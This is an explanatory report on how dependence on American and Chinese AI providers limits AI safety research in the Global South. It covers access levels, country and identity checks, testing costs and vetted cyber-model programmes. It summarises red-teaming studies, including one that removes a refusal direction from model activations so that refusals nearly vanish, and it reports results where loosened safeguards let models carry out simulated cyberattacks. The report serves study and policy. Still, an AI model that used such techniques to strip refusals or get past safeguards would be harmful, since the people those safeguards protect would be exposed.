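# How Dependence on Foreign AI Providers Constrains AI Safety Research in the Global South

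## What safety research needs from a model, and who supplies it

AI safety research studies how AI systems come to behave in harmful or unintended ways and how to prevent it. Much of it now concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text and produce text in response to users. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable models. Researchers in the Global South (the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, sometimes called the "Global Majority") therefore mostly study systems that foreign companies own and update. Their progress depends on what the provider, the company that develops a model and controls its use or release, allows them to do with the model.

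What researchers can do with a model depends largely on whether they have its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the provider's services. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model if they accept its licence, which may set conditions.

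Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, but safety researchers have worked mainly in English. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) included Swahili in a safety test of AI agents because it is a national language in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, where people use it in health care, schools and banking. A researcher in Nairobi might want to know whether a model still refuses harmful requests in Swahili, what causes any failures, and how to fix them.

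### One model, three questions

To learn whether the refusals hold, she has to send prompts and read the replies. This is called black-box access, because she sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Trying to make the model misbehave to find its faults is called red-teaming. To send more than a few prompts, she needs an API, which lets her own program send inputs to the provider's servers, usually for a fee per token (a piece of text, often part of a word).

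*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in ten African languages, including Swahili. For each local scenario, Grok 3, a language model from xAI, generated harmless and harmful prompts, and native speakers then labelled the prompts and checked the translations. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as aid organisations raising money for refugees in Goma, in the eastern Congo. The harmless prompt is a question about how to register a charity there, and the harmful one is a request for a phishing email in the name of the UN refugee agency. A different language model judged the replies of ten models. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model from OpenAI, averaged 96.7 out of 100 for handling risk in the African languages and scored 98.8 on English translations of the same prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English.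 Many of the weaker models' replies were broken or irrelevant text that neither helped nor refused. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal will therefore make a model look safer in Swahili than it is.

The providers' safeguards against misuse interfered even with this work to measure safety. When the team tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the judge, 71% of its judgments on harmful prompts in African languages failed or were blocked, compared with 63% in English. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a wider gap, at 36% in African languages and 5% in English. The team settled on GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost never blocked a judgment.

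Why refusals fail is a harder matter, because two different faults look the same from outside. The model may not register that a Swahili request is harmful, or it may register the harm and answer anyway. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, set out to separate the two in three open-weight models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of text on the web, and 43.9% in six languages with little, including Swahili. The researchers recorded the models' activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it reads a prompt. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in the well-resourced languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction *v*, and any new prompt *x* with activation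 *h*(*x*) gets a harmfulness score:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

When they removed this direction from the activations, refusals of harmful prompts fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two, so the direction does affect refusal. In the six low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts well in most cases. But the harmful prompts scored lower than their English or French counterparts, and so were less likely to reach the range in which the models refuse. On this account, the model often represents a prompt as harmful but does not refuse it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) instead reports that the internal representation of harm does degrade in lower-resource languages under a harder test. Both sides rely on activations, so a researcher with only API access cannot help resolve the disagreement.

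Repairing a model means changing it or intervening in its computation. Aziz and colleagues intervened in the computation. Their method checks each prompt's harmfulness against a threshold, which they reset with a few dozen examples in the target language. It then adds the direction to the activations if the prompt looks harmful and removes it if not. The gap between refusals of harmful and of harmless prompts rose to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two earlier methods. Azime and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change its behaviour. Safety fine-tuning aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave more reliably. Their fine-tuning raised one small model's score for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8, and had mixed results on another. The team held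 the weights of the models it retrained, and did not change the closed models it had tested.

### The levels of access

Between a chat window and a full copy of the weights lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Safety work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | Type prompts by hand, with the provider's filters in place | Small behavioural tests; red-teaming by hand |
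| API sampling | Send prompts by program and collect many replies | Behavioural tests on large prompt sets; automated red-teaming that needs only the replies |
| Token probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next token | More exact estimates of behaviour; red-teaming that uses the probabilities as a guide |
| Fine-tuning service | Supply examples on which the provider retrains a hosted copy | Safety fine-tuning within the provider's rules; tests for harmful abilities that lie dormant |
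| Base model | Query the model as it was before it learned to follow instructions and refuse | Comparisons that show what safety training changed; estimates of abilities that refusals hide |
| Full weights | Run, inspect, alter and copy the model | Study of internals; stronger automated attacks; safety fine-tuning of any kind |
| Training data | Read or search what the model learned from | Data audits: coverage of a language, harmful content, test questions that leaked into training |

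Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort such arrangements into black-box access, grey-box access (a limited view of the model's inner workings), white-box access (weights, activations and the ability to fine-tune) and "outside-the-box" access to data, code and documents. They argue that black-box testing is limited because testers cannot cover every possible input, so the result depends on which prompts they think of, and because a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

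The rows are not strictly ranked, and fine-tuning is especially hard to place. Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box access and its near equivalents, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) places fine-tuning on one's own data in the grey-box tier. Both placements make sense, because a fine-tuning service lets a researcher change a model without seeing its weights. Access to full weights, in turn, does not include access to the training data. Aziz and colleagues had complete copies of three models but still had to estimate how much Swahili or Yoruba the models were trained on, using each language's share of a public web archive, because developers seldom publish the mix of training data.

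Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. It is a form of structured access, meaning controlled access for approved users that goes beyond the public service. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not require a provider to keep researchers away from the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues add a condition that is not in the table, which is how long a model version stays available. Other researchers can repeat a test only if they can still use the same version after the provider has moved on to a new one.

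### Who supplies the models

American companies make most of the leading closed models. Arena, a website where users compare anonymous replies and vote for the better one, publishes a weekly ranking. Google, Anthropic and Meta made all of the top ten models in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came 22nd. OpenAI's newest model came fifth in a separate ranking for web programming. The votes measure what users like, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

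Among open-weight models, by contrast, Chinese laboratories led for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, published in October when Nvidia and Reflection, both American companies, released competing models. Franzen's *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026) reported that the phone and car maker Xiaomi had the highest-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index in September. Moonshot has since released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world by parameter count according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily Online. The gap with closed models is modest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in May 2026 that it had averaged four months since January.

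Companies and the press often call such models "open source". People's Daily Online explains that in AI the phrase mainly means open weights. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm, separates "open weight" from "fully open" models, and counts a model as fully open if it has a recognised open-source licence. Under either usage, developers don't have to release the training data.

Some suppliers are based outside the United States and China. Cohere is Canadian, Mistral is French, and the United Arab Emirates sponsors the Falcon models, as Okolo noted in *A new writing series* (2025). Some models are also adapted to African languages, but two that Azime and colleagues tested, AfriqueQwen and Sunflower, are retrained versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researcher in Nairobi therefore chooses largely between American models she can query and Chinese or American models she can download.

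### The argument that sharing deepens dependence

The fullest explanation of why this might be a problem is Grace Chege's essay *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, which Brookings, an American research institute, published in February 2025. According to Okolo's introduction to the series, Chege is a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program, which trains early-career AI safety researchers in Africa.

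Chege argues that African countries cannot match the sums spent on the largest models, yet are particularly exposed to the harm such models may do. Several authors have proposed open-access AI as a practical way for these countries to take part in safety work, since it lets outsiders scrutinise a model and modify it, for instance by safety fine-tuning. Chege accepts that benefit but objects that developers alone decide which parts of a model to share and with whom, and can change their minds. Her examples are OpenAI, which retreated from its founding promise of openness, and Mistral, which followed. Governments that regard AI as a matter of national security may restrict sharing further. She concludes that the more African researchers build their work on shared models, the more they are at the mercy of the companies and countries that share them. She supports this with one researcher's account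 of meeting scepticism when he asked for models, and lists scarce hardware, electricity and funding as further obstacles.

OpenAI has since published the weights of some smaller models, including GPT-OSS 20B, which Azime and colleagues tested. This weakens the claim of a steady retreat from openness, but the main point still holds because OpenAI alone made both decisions.

Chege's definition of "open-access AI" presents a larger difficulty. It covers any form of model-sharing, including staged releases, cloud services and APIs as well as downloadable weights, so even a closed model with a paid API counts. But the benefits and dangers she describes apply to different ends of this range. An API lets researchers examine a model's outputs but not modify the model, unless the provider also offers fine-tuning, and the provider can withdraw access at any time. Downloaded weights allow both scrutiny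 and modification, and the provider cannot delete a laboratory's copy, though it can decline to release the next version. Researchers depend on the provider in both cases, but much more so when they use an API.

The argument also combines three claims that need separate evidence. The first, that providers or governments refuse or restrict access, is the easiest to establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access to the leading systems, often no more than an API, as "dependent on developer discretion", and access to internals as highly limited.

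Another claim is that the restrictions fall harder on poorer countries. Showing this would require evidence that a request succeeds from one country and fails from another, or that a uniform condition, such as a fee or an identity check, is much harder for one group to meet. The fact that researchers cannot download Claude is not evidence of this, because the restriction applies in every country. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives four examples of outside bodies with deeper access, two government institutes and two non-profits, all American or British. That fits the claim, but these bodies are also among the most established in the field, so their access could be due to location, reputation or both.

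The remaining claim, that safety research suffers as a result, is the hardest to test, because there is little record of studies that nobody ran. *AfriGuard* is evidence both for and against it. The team finished its work using both closed and open-weight models, but its two lead authors are at a German university and one co-author is at Cohere's research arm, so the study is weak evidence of what a group based wholly in Nairobi could do. Much of the study's narrowing was due to money. The team used one wording of each test question for the paid models and five for the others, and it judged the replies of only some models because judging was expensive. The blocked judgments were a restriction on access, which the team got round by using a rival provider's model. But the team could not examine the internals of GPT-5.6 Luna to find out why its refusals held up so much better than Llama's, and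 a larger budget would not have given it that access.

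## Country lists, identity checks, payment and refused requests

Sign-up is the easiest stage at which to check whether restrictions fall harder on poorer countries, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve. Anyone who tries to open an OpenAI account or create an API key from a country not on OpenAI's list gets an error message, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*. The researcher in Nairobi passes this check, but she may then have to prove her identity, find a card the provider accepts, apply for a subsidy if she cannot pay, and keep her account open once her prompts begin to look like misuse.

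### Which countries the providers leave out

The World Bank sorts economies into four groups by national income per person. ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a table from an American accreditor of pharmacy degrees, lists the income group of almost every economy, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) names six countries that moved up a group in July. Together they put 24 economies in the low-income group and 46 in the lower-middle-income group. The table below shows which of these were missing from the API lists of OpenAI and Google in June 2026, and from Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* in April. Anthropic's list covers the Claude app, and the company has a separate list for its API.

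| List | Low-income countries missing (of 24) | Lower-middle-income countries missing (of 46) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API | 2: North Korea, Syria | None |
| Google, Gemini API | 3: Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria | 1: Myanmar |
| Anthropic, Claude app | 11: Afghanistan, Central African Republic, DR Congo, Eritrea, Mali, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria, Yemen | 2: Myanmar, Nicaragua |

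Ethiopia and Venezuela have no income group this year. Ethiopia was on both API lists but not on Anthropic's. Addis Insight's *Claude AI Expands Access to Ethiopia* (2026) reported that by May Anthropic had opened Claude to Ethiopians, who had previously needed workarounds such as VPNs (services that disguise a user's location). Venezuela is only on Google's list. All three lists omit China, Cuba and Iran, which are upper-middle-income countries.

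Country blocks are therefore fairly narrow. OpenAI serves 68 of the 70 poorer economies, including Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. All three companies serve Kenya, Nigeria, India and Bangladesh, so country blocks don't explain why a team in Nairobi or Dhaka has not tested their models. Google also suggests that people in unlisted countries try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

Anthropic left out more countries, and these gaps matter more. Seven of the eleven low-income countries it left out are in Africa, including the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In April 2026, a researcher in Goma, the Congolese city in Azime and colleagues' fraud scenario, could not have opened a Claude account to test how the model handles a fraud aimed at her city.

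American sanctions law cannot explain all of these gaps, because it binds all three companies equally and their lists differ. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* cited "legal, regulatory, and security risks". It explained only the security risks, saying that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that Chinese companies had been using Claude through subsidiaries abroad. Anthropic therefore barred any company that is more than half owned by firms with headquarters in unlisted regions, even if it buys Claude through a cloud service. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, which suggests that the company took the risk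 seriously. But concern about Chinese subsidiaries does little to explain why Anthropic left out the Central African Republic. Legal risk may have kept the country off the list, or Anthropic may have seen too little business there to justify the work.

Anthropic has since tightened the rules again. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026), a Russian report from November, describes a policy that covers the apps, the API, partner clouds and resellers. It bars any organisation registered or headquartered in an unlisted country, including its employees abroad. A lecturer at a university in Kabul could not use Claude for her job even during a year in Nairobi. The policy also bars companies owned or controlled by citizens of unlisted countries, which would exclude a small research company set up in Kenya by Afghan refugees. The report names Afghanistan,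 Myanmar, North Korea, Syria and Yemen as still unlisted. It mentions none of the seven African countries, so Anthropic may have added some of them since April, or the report's list may be incomplete.

Ukraine is outside the Global South, but it is the best-described example of how coarse such rules can be. Anthropic serves Ukraine except for five regions that Russia wholly or partly occupies. According to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, the company excluded whole regions, which cut off the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson even though Ukraine holds them. Organisations registered there lose access even for staff who work elsewhere.

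### Proof of identity

A researcher in a listed country may still face a further check, because OpenAI can require customers to verify themselves before they use certain models, features or programmes, according to its *API Organization Verification*. For identity verification, she needs an original, physical, unexpired government document with her photograph, from a country on OpenAI's list, and a device that can take a clear picture of it. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits, but refuses photocopies, scans, student cards and digital identity cards. It may also ask for a selfie. For business verification, it asks for the organisation's legal name and address, and sometimes for a tax or registration number and official documents.

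OpenAI does not list which models require this. Customers find out from a prompt or notice in their account, and approval for one product does not necessarily cover another. A team comparing ten models may therefore discover halfway through that it cannot use one of them.

Verification is easy for a Kenyan academic with a passport and a registered university. It is harder for a volunteer group that has never registered as a legal body, because it has no business documents to send. The outcome can be unclear for people living outside their own country. A Syrian scientist in Nairobi may hold a Kenyan residence permit, which is an accepted document, but OpenAI also requires that the document come from "your country's government", and Syria is not a supported country. Whether she passes depends on how the checker interprets that phrase.

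OpenAI will not manually override a failed identity check or give further details about a particular decision, though some applicants can retry or appeal. Someone who fails keeps her existing access, so failing limits which models she can study but does not close her account. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This presumably makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but it also means that a researcher who has verified her own account cannot verify her laboratory's. How often these restrictions stop researchers in poorer countries is unknown.

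### Paying for the test

The country lists apply to payment cards as well as to people. OpenAI blocks users who pay with a method from an unlisted country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Anthropic advises customers whose card is declined to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and that Anthropic supports billing there. A Syrian researcher who has moved to Nairobi and still banks at home could fail either test. Even an accepted card is of little use if the issuing bank restricts spending in dollars. Buying Claude through Microsoft's Azure cloud does not avoid the problem, because Microsoft also requires a paid account with a valid payment method.

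The size of the bill depends on the language. Suppose the researcher in Nairobi sends a closed model 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each and gets replies of the same length, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. In English, she pays for 5 million tokens in each direction:

5 × $4 + 5 × $20 = $120

The test will probably cost more in Swahili. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually keeps common English words whole and breaks up words from languages that were rare in the text it was built on. If Swahili prompts and replies take *k* times as many tokens as the same content in English, the test costs $120 × *k*. With an illustrative *k* of 3, it costs $360. The actual value of *k* varies by language and tokenizer. She can measure it before spending much by comparing token counts for a few hundred sentences and their translations.

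Most of the extra cost comes from the replies, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. If she capped replies at 500 tokens, the Swahili test would cost $160 instead of $360, but a typical reply would be cut off a third of the way through. The test would still catch most refusals, which usually come in the first sentence, but it might miss harmful instructions later in the reply. The capped test could therefore make the model look safer than it is.

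These sums multiply quickly, because a serious study repeats the test in several languages and words each question in more than one way.

| Token factor *k* | One language | Ten languages | Ten languages, five wordings of each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $1,200 | $6,000 |
| 2 | $240 | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| 3 | $360 | $3,600 | $18,000 |

A person or another model must then judge the replies. If a second model at the same prices reads each prompt and reply and returns a 100-token verdict, it adds $60 to the English test and $140 to a Swahili test with three times the tokens. These figures are for testing one model. Azime and colleagues compared ten, and they used five wordings only for the models they did not have to pay for, probably because of costs like those in the table.

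Local budgets are harder to establish. Chege's Brookings essay cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African data-science platform. Only 1% had graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that run large models) on their premises. Another 4% paid to use them over the internet, and most of those could afford about $1,000 a month. The remaining 95% worked on ordinary laptops or used free cloud tools with tight limits. At $1,000 a month, the $360 test would use more than a third of one month's budget, and the largest study in the table would use a year and a half of that budget. For the 95%, any bill would be a new expense. But the survey covered data scientists in general, and a safety researcher with a foreign grant may have much more to spend.

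Daily limits make free access to Google's Gemini models slow. *Google AI Studio*, an independent guide to Google's free service, lists limits of 20 requests a day for Gemini 3 Flash and 500 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, as of April 2026. A test of 10,000 prompts would therefore take 500 days on Flash and 20 on Flash-Lite. The limit for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, was 14,400 requests a day, so a researcher could finish the same test on it within a day.

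According to the same guide, Google trains on data from its free users unless they are in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. If a researcher in Nairobi uses the free service for red-teaming, Google may therefore train later models on the prompts she wrote to test them. A researcher in Berlin can run the same test for free and keep her prompts out of training. The terms do differ by place here, but only users in Europe are exempt, and Americans get the same treatment as Kenyans.

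### Asking for subsidised access

Some providers help researchers who cannot pay. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report for the consultancy AWO supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers and interviewed researchers. In 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection took applications for discounted API use. Applicants described their project and background, then waited about four weeks for a review at Anthropic and four to six at OpenAI. Anthropic still ran its External Researcher Access Program in 2025, and its help pages address researchers in countries where Claude is unavailable.

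Harrington and Vermeulen found it somewhat unclear how the companies chose among applicants. They warned that a company in control of its own scheme can favour research that matches its priorities or is less of a threat to its business. An applicant studying fraud in Swahili therefore depends on the company's interest in that subject. If accepted, she gets a discount on an API that paying customers can already use. Harrington and Vermeulen also noted that researchers often could not get base models or see the filters around a model, and the discount does not provide access to either.

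Only researchers based in the United States can apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a scheme funded by the American government that gives out computing time and API credits donated by companies. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, which would pay for some 10,000 runs of the $120 test. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, as well as access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It is reasonable for a country to spend its research budget on its own researchers, but the rule meant that the researcher in Nairobi could not compete for any of this support, however good her proposal.

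The evidence that companies treat individual applicants differently because of their location is much weaker, and consists of the interview behind Chege's remark about scepticism. On 27 January 2025 she spoke to Sienka Dounia, a technical alignment researcher at the ILINA Program, where she also works. In her Brookings essay, she reports in a single sentence that scepticism is one of the challenges he faces when he asks for access to models. She does not say which developers he asked, what kind of access he wanted, or whether they eventually refused him. A sceptical reply may reflect his country, his institution, his experience or the risks of his proposal, and developers may be just as sceptical of unknown researchers in the United States. His account is a reason to look for a pattern, but finding one would require figures on applications and awards by country.

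Harrington and Vermeulen report that even Britain's well-connected AI Safety Institute struggled in 2024 to test models before release, although several companies had agreed to allow it. One reported reason was that the companies feared setting a precedent for other countries. If that fear made them hesitate over Britain, a safety institute in Kenya or India could expect more difficulty getting access.

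### When red-teaming looks like misuse

A researcher who obtains an account can still lose it for doing safety research. All six developers in Harrington and Vermeulen's review prohibited producing harmful content, and red-teaming often involves deliberately trying to produce it. A company that monitors for misuse cannot tell from a prompt alone whether a safety researcher or a criminal typed it.

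The companies have good reasons to monitor how people use their models. OpenAI and Microsoft detected a hacking group by monitoring what its members asked. In September 2026, Anthropic stopped five attempts to use its models to create dangerous viruses, 72news.ru reported. If a provider exempted everyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would soon make the same claim.

Harrington and Vermeulen cite work by Longpre and colleagues, who found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney had all suspended people doing research in the public interest. Such suspensions seemed to be rare, but few of the companies had an adequate appeals process. OpenAI was one that let suspended users appeal.

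A safe harbour is a promise not to punish or sue researchers who look for faults in good faith and report them responsibly. In July 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. A year later, Harrington and Vermeulen judged that the safe harbours in the companies' reporting schemes might still be too weak, and that fear of legal trouble might still deter research. That fear is probably greater for a researcher abroad who would have to answer an American company without a university lawyer.

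Providers can choose to protect red-teamers from bans. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied special APIs that did not ban people for inappropriate prompts and allowed a high volume of requests. However, participants had to use secure laptops on site in Las Vegas. Chege's Brookings essay lists money and strict visa rules among the barriers that keep African researchers out of international safety networks, and both would have made it hard for the researcher in Nairobi to take part.

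OpenAI's identity checks have since made a suspension harder to recover from. In 2024 a researcher who lost an account might have opened another. OpenAI now lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so she may be unable to regain access to the models that require verification, and a second attempt to verify can get her blocked. Unlike a researcher at a large laboratory, someone who works alone has no colleagues who can verify in her place.

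## Models released only to chosen organisations

The researcher in Nairobi can pass every check on country, identity and payment and still be unable to use a company's most capable model. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing some models only to customers they had vetted. Both companies said they did this because the models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do great damage with them.

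### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced its scheme on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a new model called Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and instead gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. NDTV (2026) reported that most of these early partners were American companies.

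Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million in credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 10,000-prompt test that cost $120 in the earlier example would cost $750 in English (5 × $25 + 5 × $125) and $2,250 in a language that needs three times as many tokens. A small laboratory would therefore have needed credits as well as an invitation to use the model.

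On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care, communications and hardware. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet the company's security requirements, but does not list them. It also says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

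That yardstick favours organisations whose software is used across borders. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even an attack that shut down its whole electricity grid would affect too few people to meet it. Belgium is much smaller, but Swift, the payments network used by banks worldwide, is based there and was reportedly among the recipients. The figure describes most partners and is not a formal minimum, so a Kenyan utility could still be chosen, but only for some other reason.

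Anthropic did not name the countries. Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's powerful AI* repeats a list from the Financial Times: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, Japan, South Korea and India. India is the only low- or middle-income country among the 14, and none is in Africa or Latin America. Adding the United States and Britain makes 16, which would fit Anthropic's "more than 15". However, the company's post does not confirm the list or rule out an African member.

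The evidence for India's inclusion is also thin. NDTV's report relies on one unnamed source. The Free Press Journal reported that the number of Indian recipients was in single digits and that Nasscom, the software industry's trade body, and the country's IT ministry had held meetings to seek access. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* cites a Bloomberg report that the recipients would include the technology companies Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services and CERT-In, the government's cyber emergency team. Organisations spent two months pressing Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A country without a large software industry has less leverage when lobbying for access.

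Anthropic has since made the scheme much easier to enter. On 6 October it merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its other models. Security professionals can now apply for one of three tiers, all of which include the newer Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The tiers depend on the kind of work an applicant does, so a bank's security team in Nairobi could qualify for the lowest one. The team would also need a paid account, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so the country and payment rules would apply again. It is not publicly known whether any African organisation has joined.

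The lowest tier is also far more limited than the others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 made five attempts at each of ten simulated cyber operations. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. In the lowest tier, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. In the middle tier, which individual researchers cannot apply for, they blocked none, and the model succeeded 34 times.

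### OpenAI's programme and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* describes it as a way to automate identity checks so that safeguards would interfere with legitimate security work less often. The company now offers this access as Daybreak. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen security requests to general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specially for security work.

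| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams at companies, non-profits, universities and public bodies; individuals with a record of reporting software flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Government and company red teams; security testing firms | The above, plus authorised simulated attacks |
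| Anthropic, Specialized Access | A few organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Testing power grids, flight systems, telecoms and bank-transfer networks |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Advanced research on flaws, exploit development, authorised security testing |

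"Red team" in these names means people who attack computer systems with the owner's permission. It doesn't refer to red-teaming the AI model.

OpenAI's tiers differ even more than Anthropic's in what they allow. The company measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the public safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% through Daybreak Red. Individuals can apply for Red, which makes it more open than Anthropic's middle tier. Applicants must verify their identity and sign legal statements, and since September individual members have also needed a physical security key.

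By contrast, OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship model, to chosen organisations for only a few days. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company had delayed the model because of the hacking abilities it showed in safety tests. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) set out a staged release from 3 September, starting with a limited set of organisations and reaching paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days. For most users, the lasting restriction is that the public version refuses advanced security requests.

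GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI released on 5 November, remains restricted. Selected Daybreak Red customers received it first, and the rest were due to get it over the following weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The researcher in Nairobi can test Astra's refusals through the API, but she needs approval to study a model trained to refuse less.

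OpenAI has also favoured some countries. In June, its *Daybreak* (2026) announced partnerships under Trusted Access for Cyber with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and European Union bodies, and Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) added Poland. None of these partners is in the Global South. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months, starting with the United States and extending to unnamed "partner countries" within weeks.

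OpenAI decides centrally who gets the subsidy, which fits poorly with its stated principles. SecurityBrief UK reported that the company does not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Its verification rules may respect that principle, but the subsidy decision may determine whether a hospital with no security budget can take part.

### Governments that test models before release

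A few governments see models before the public does. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute to evaluate, according to SecurityBrief UK. CAISI also worked with OpenAI to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber before release. The Free Press Journal reported that the UK institute had early access to Mythos Preview.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) points out that such access depends on voluntary arrangements with the companies. Liz Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. She argues that countries outside the international network of safety institutes lose the chance to test foreign systems that may be safe where they were built but unsafe where they are used.

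CAISI founded that network in November 2024, and it took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a year later. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only member in the Global South. India and Brazil are not members, although the network arranged to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

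Membership does not seem to give institutes access to unreleased models. The network mostly works on methods. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul as they completed a guide for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full abilities. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France wrote papers to go with it. The American and British institutes, whose governments deal with the companies directly, ran all the pre-release tests described above.

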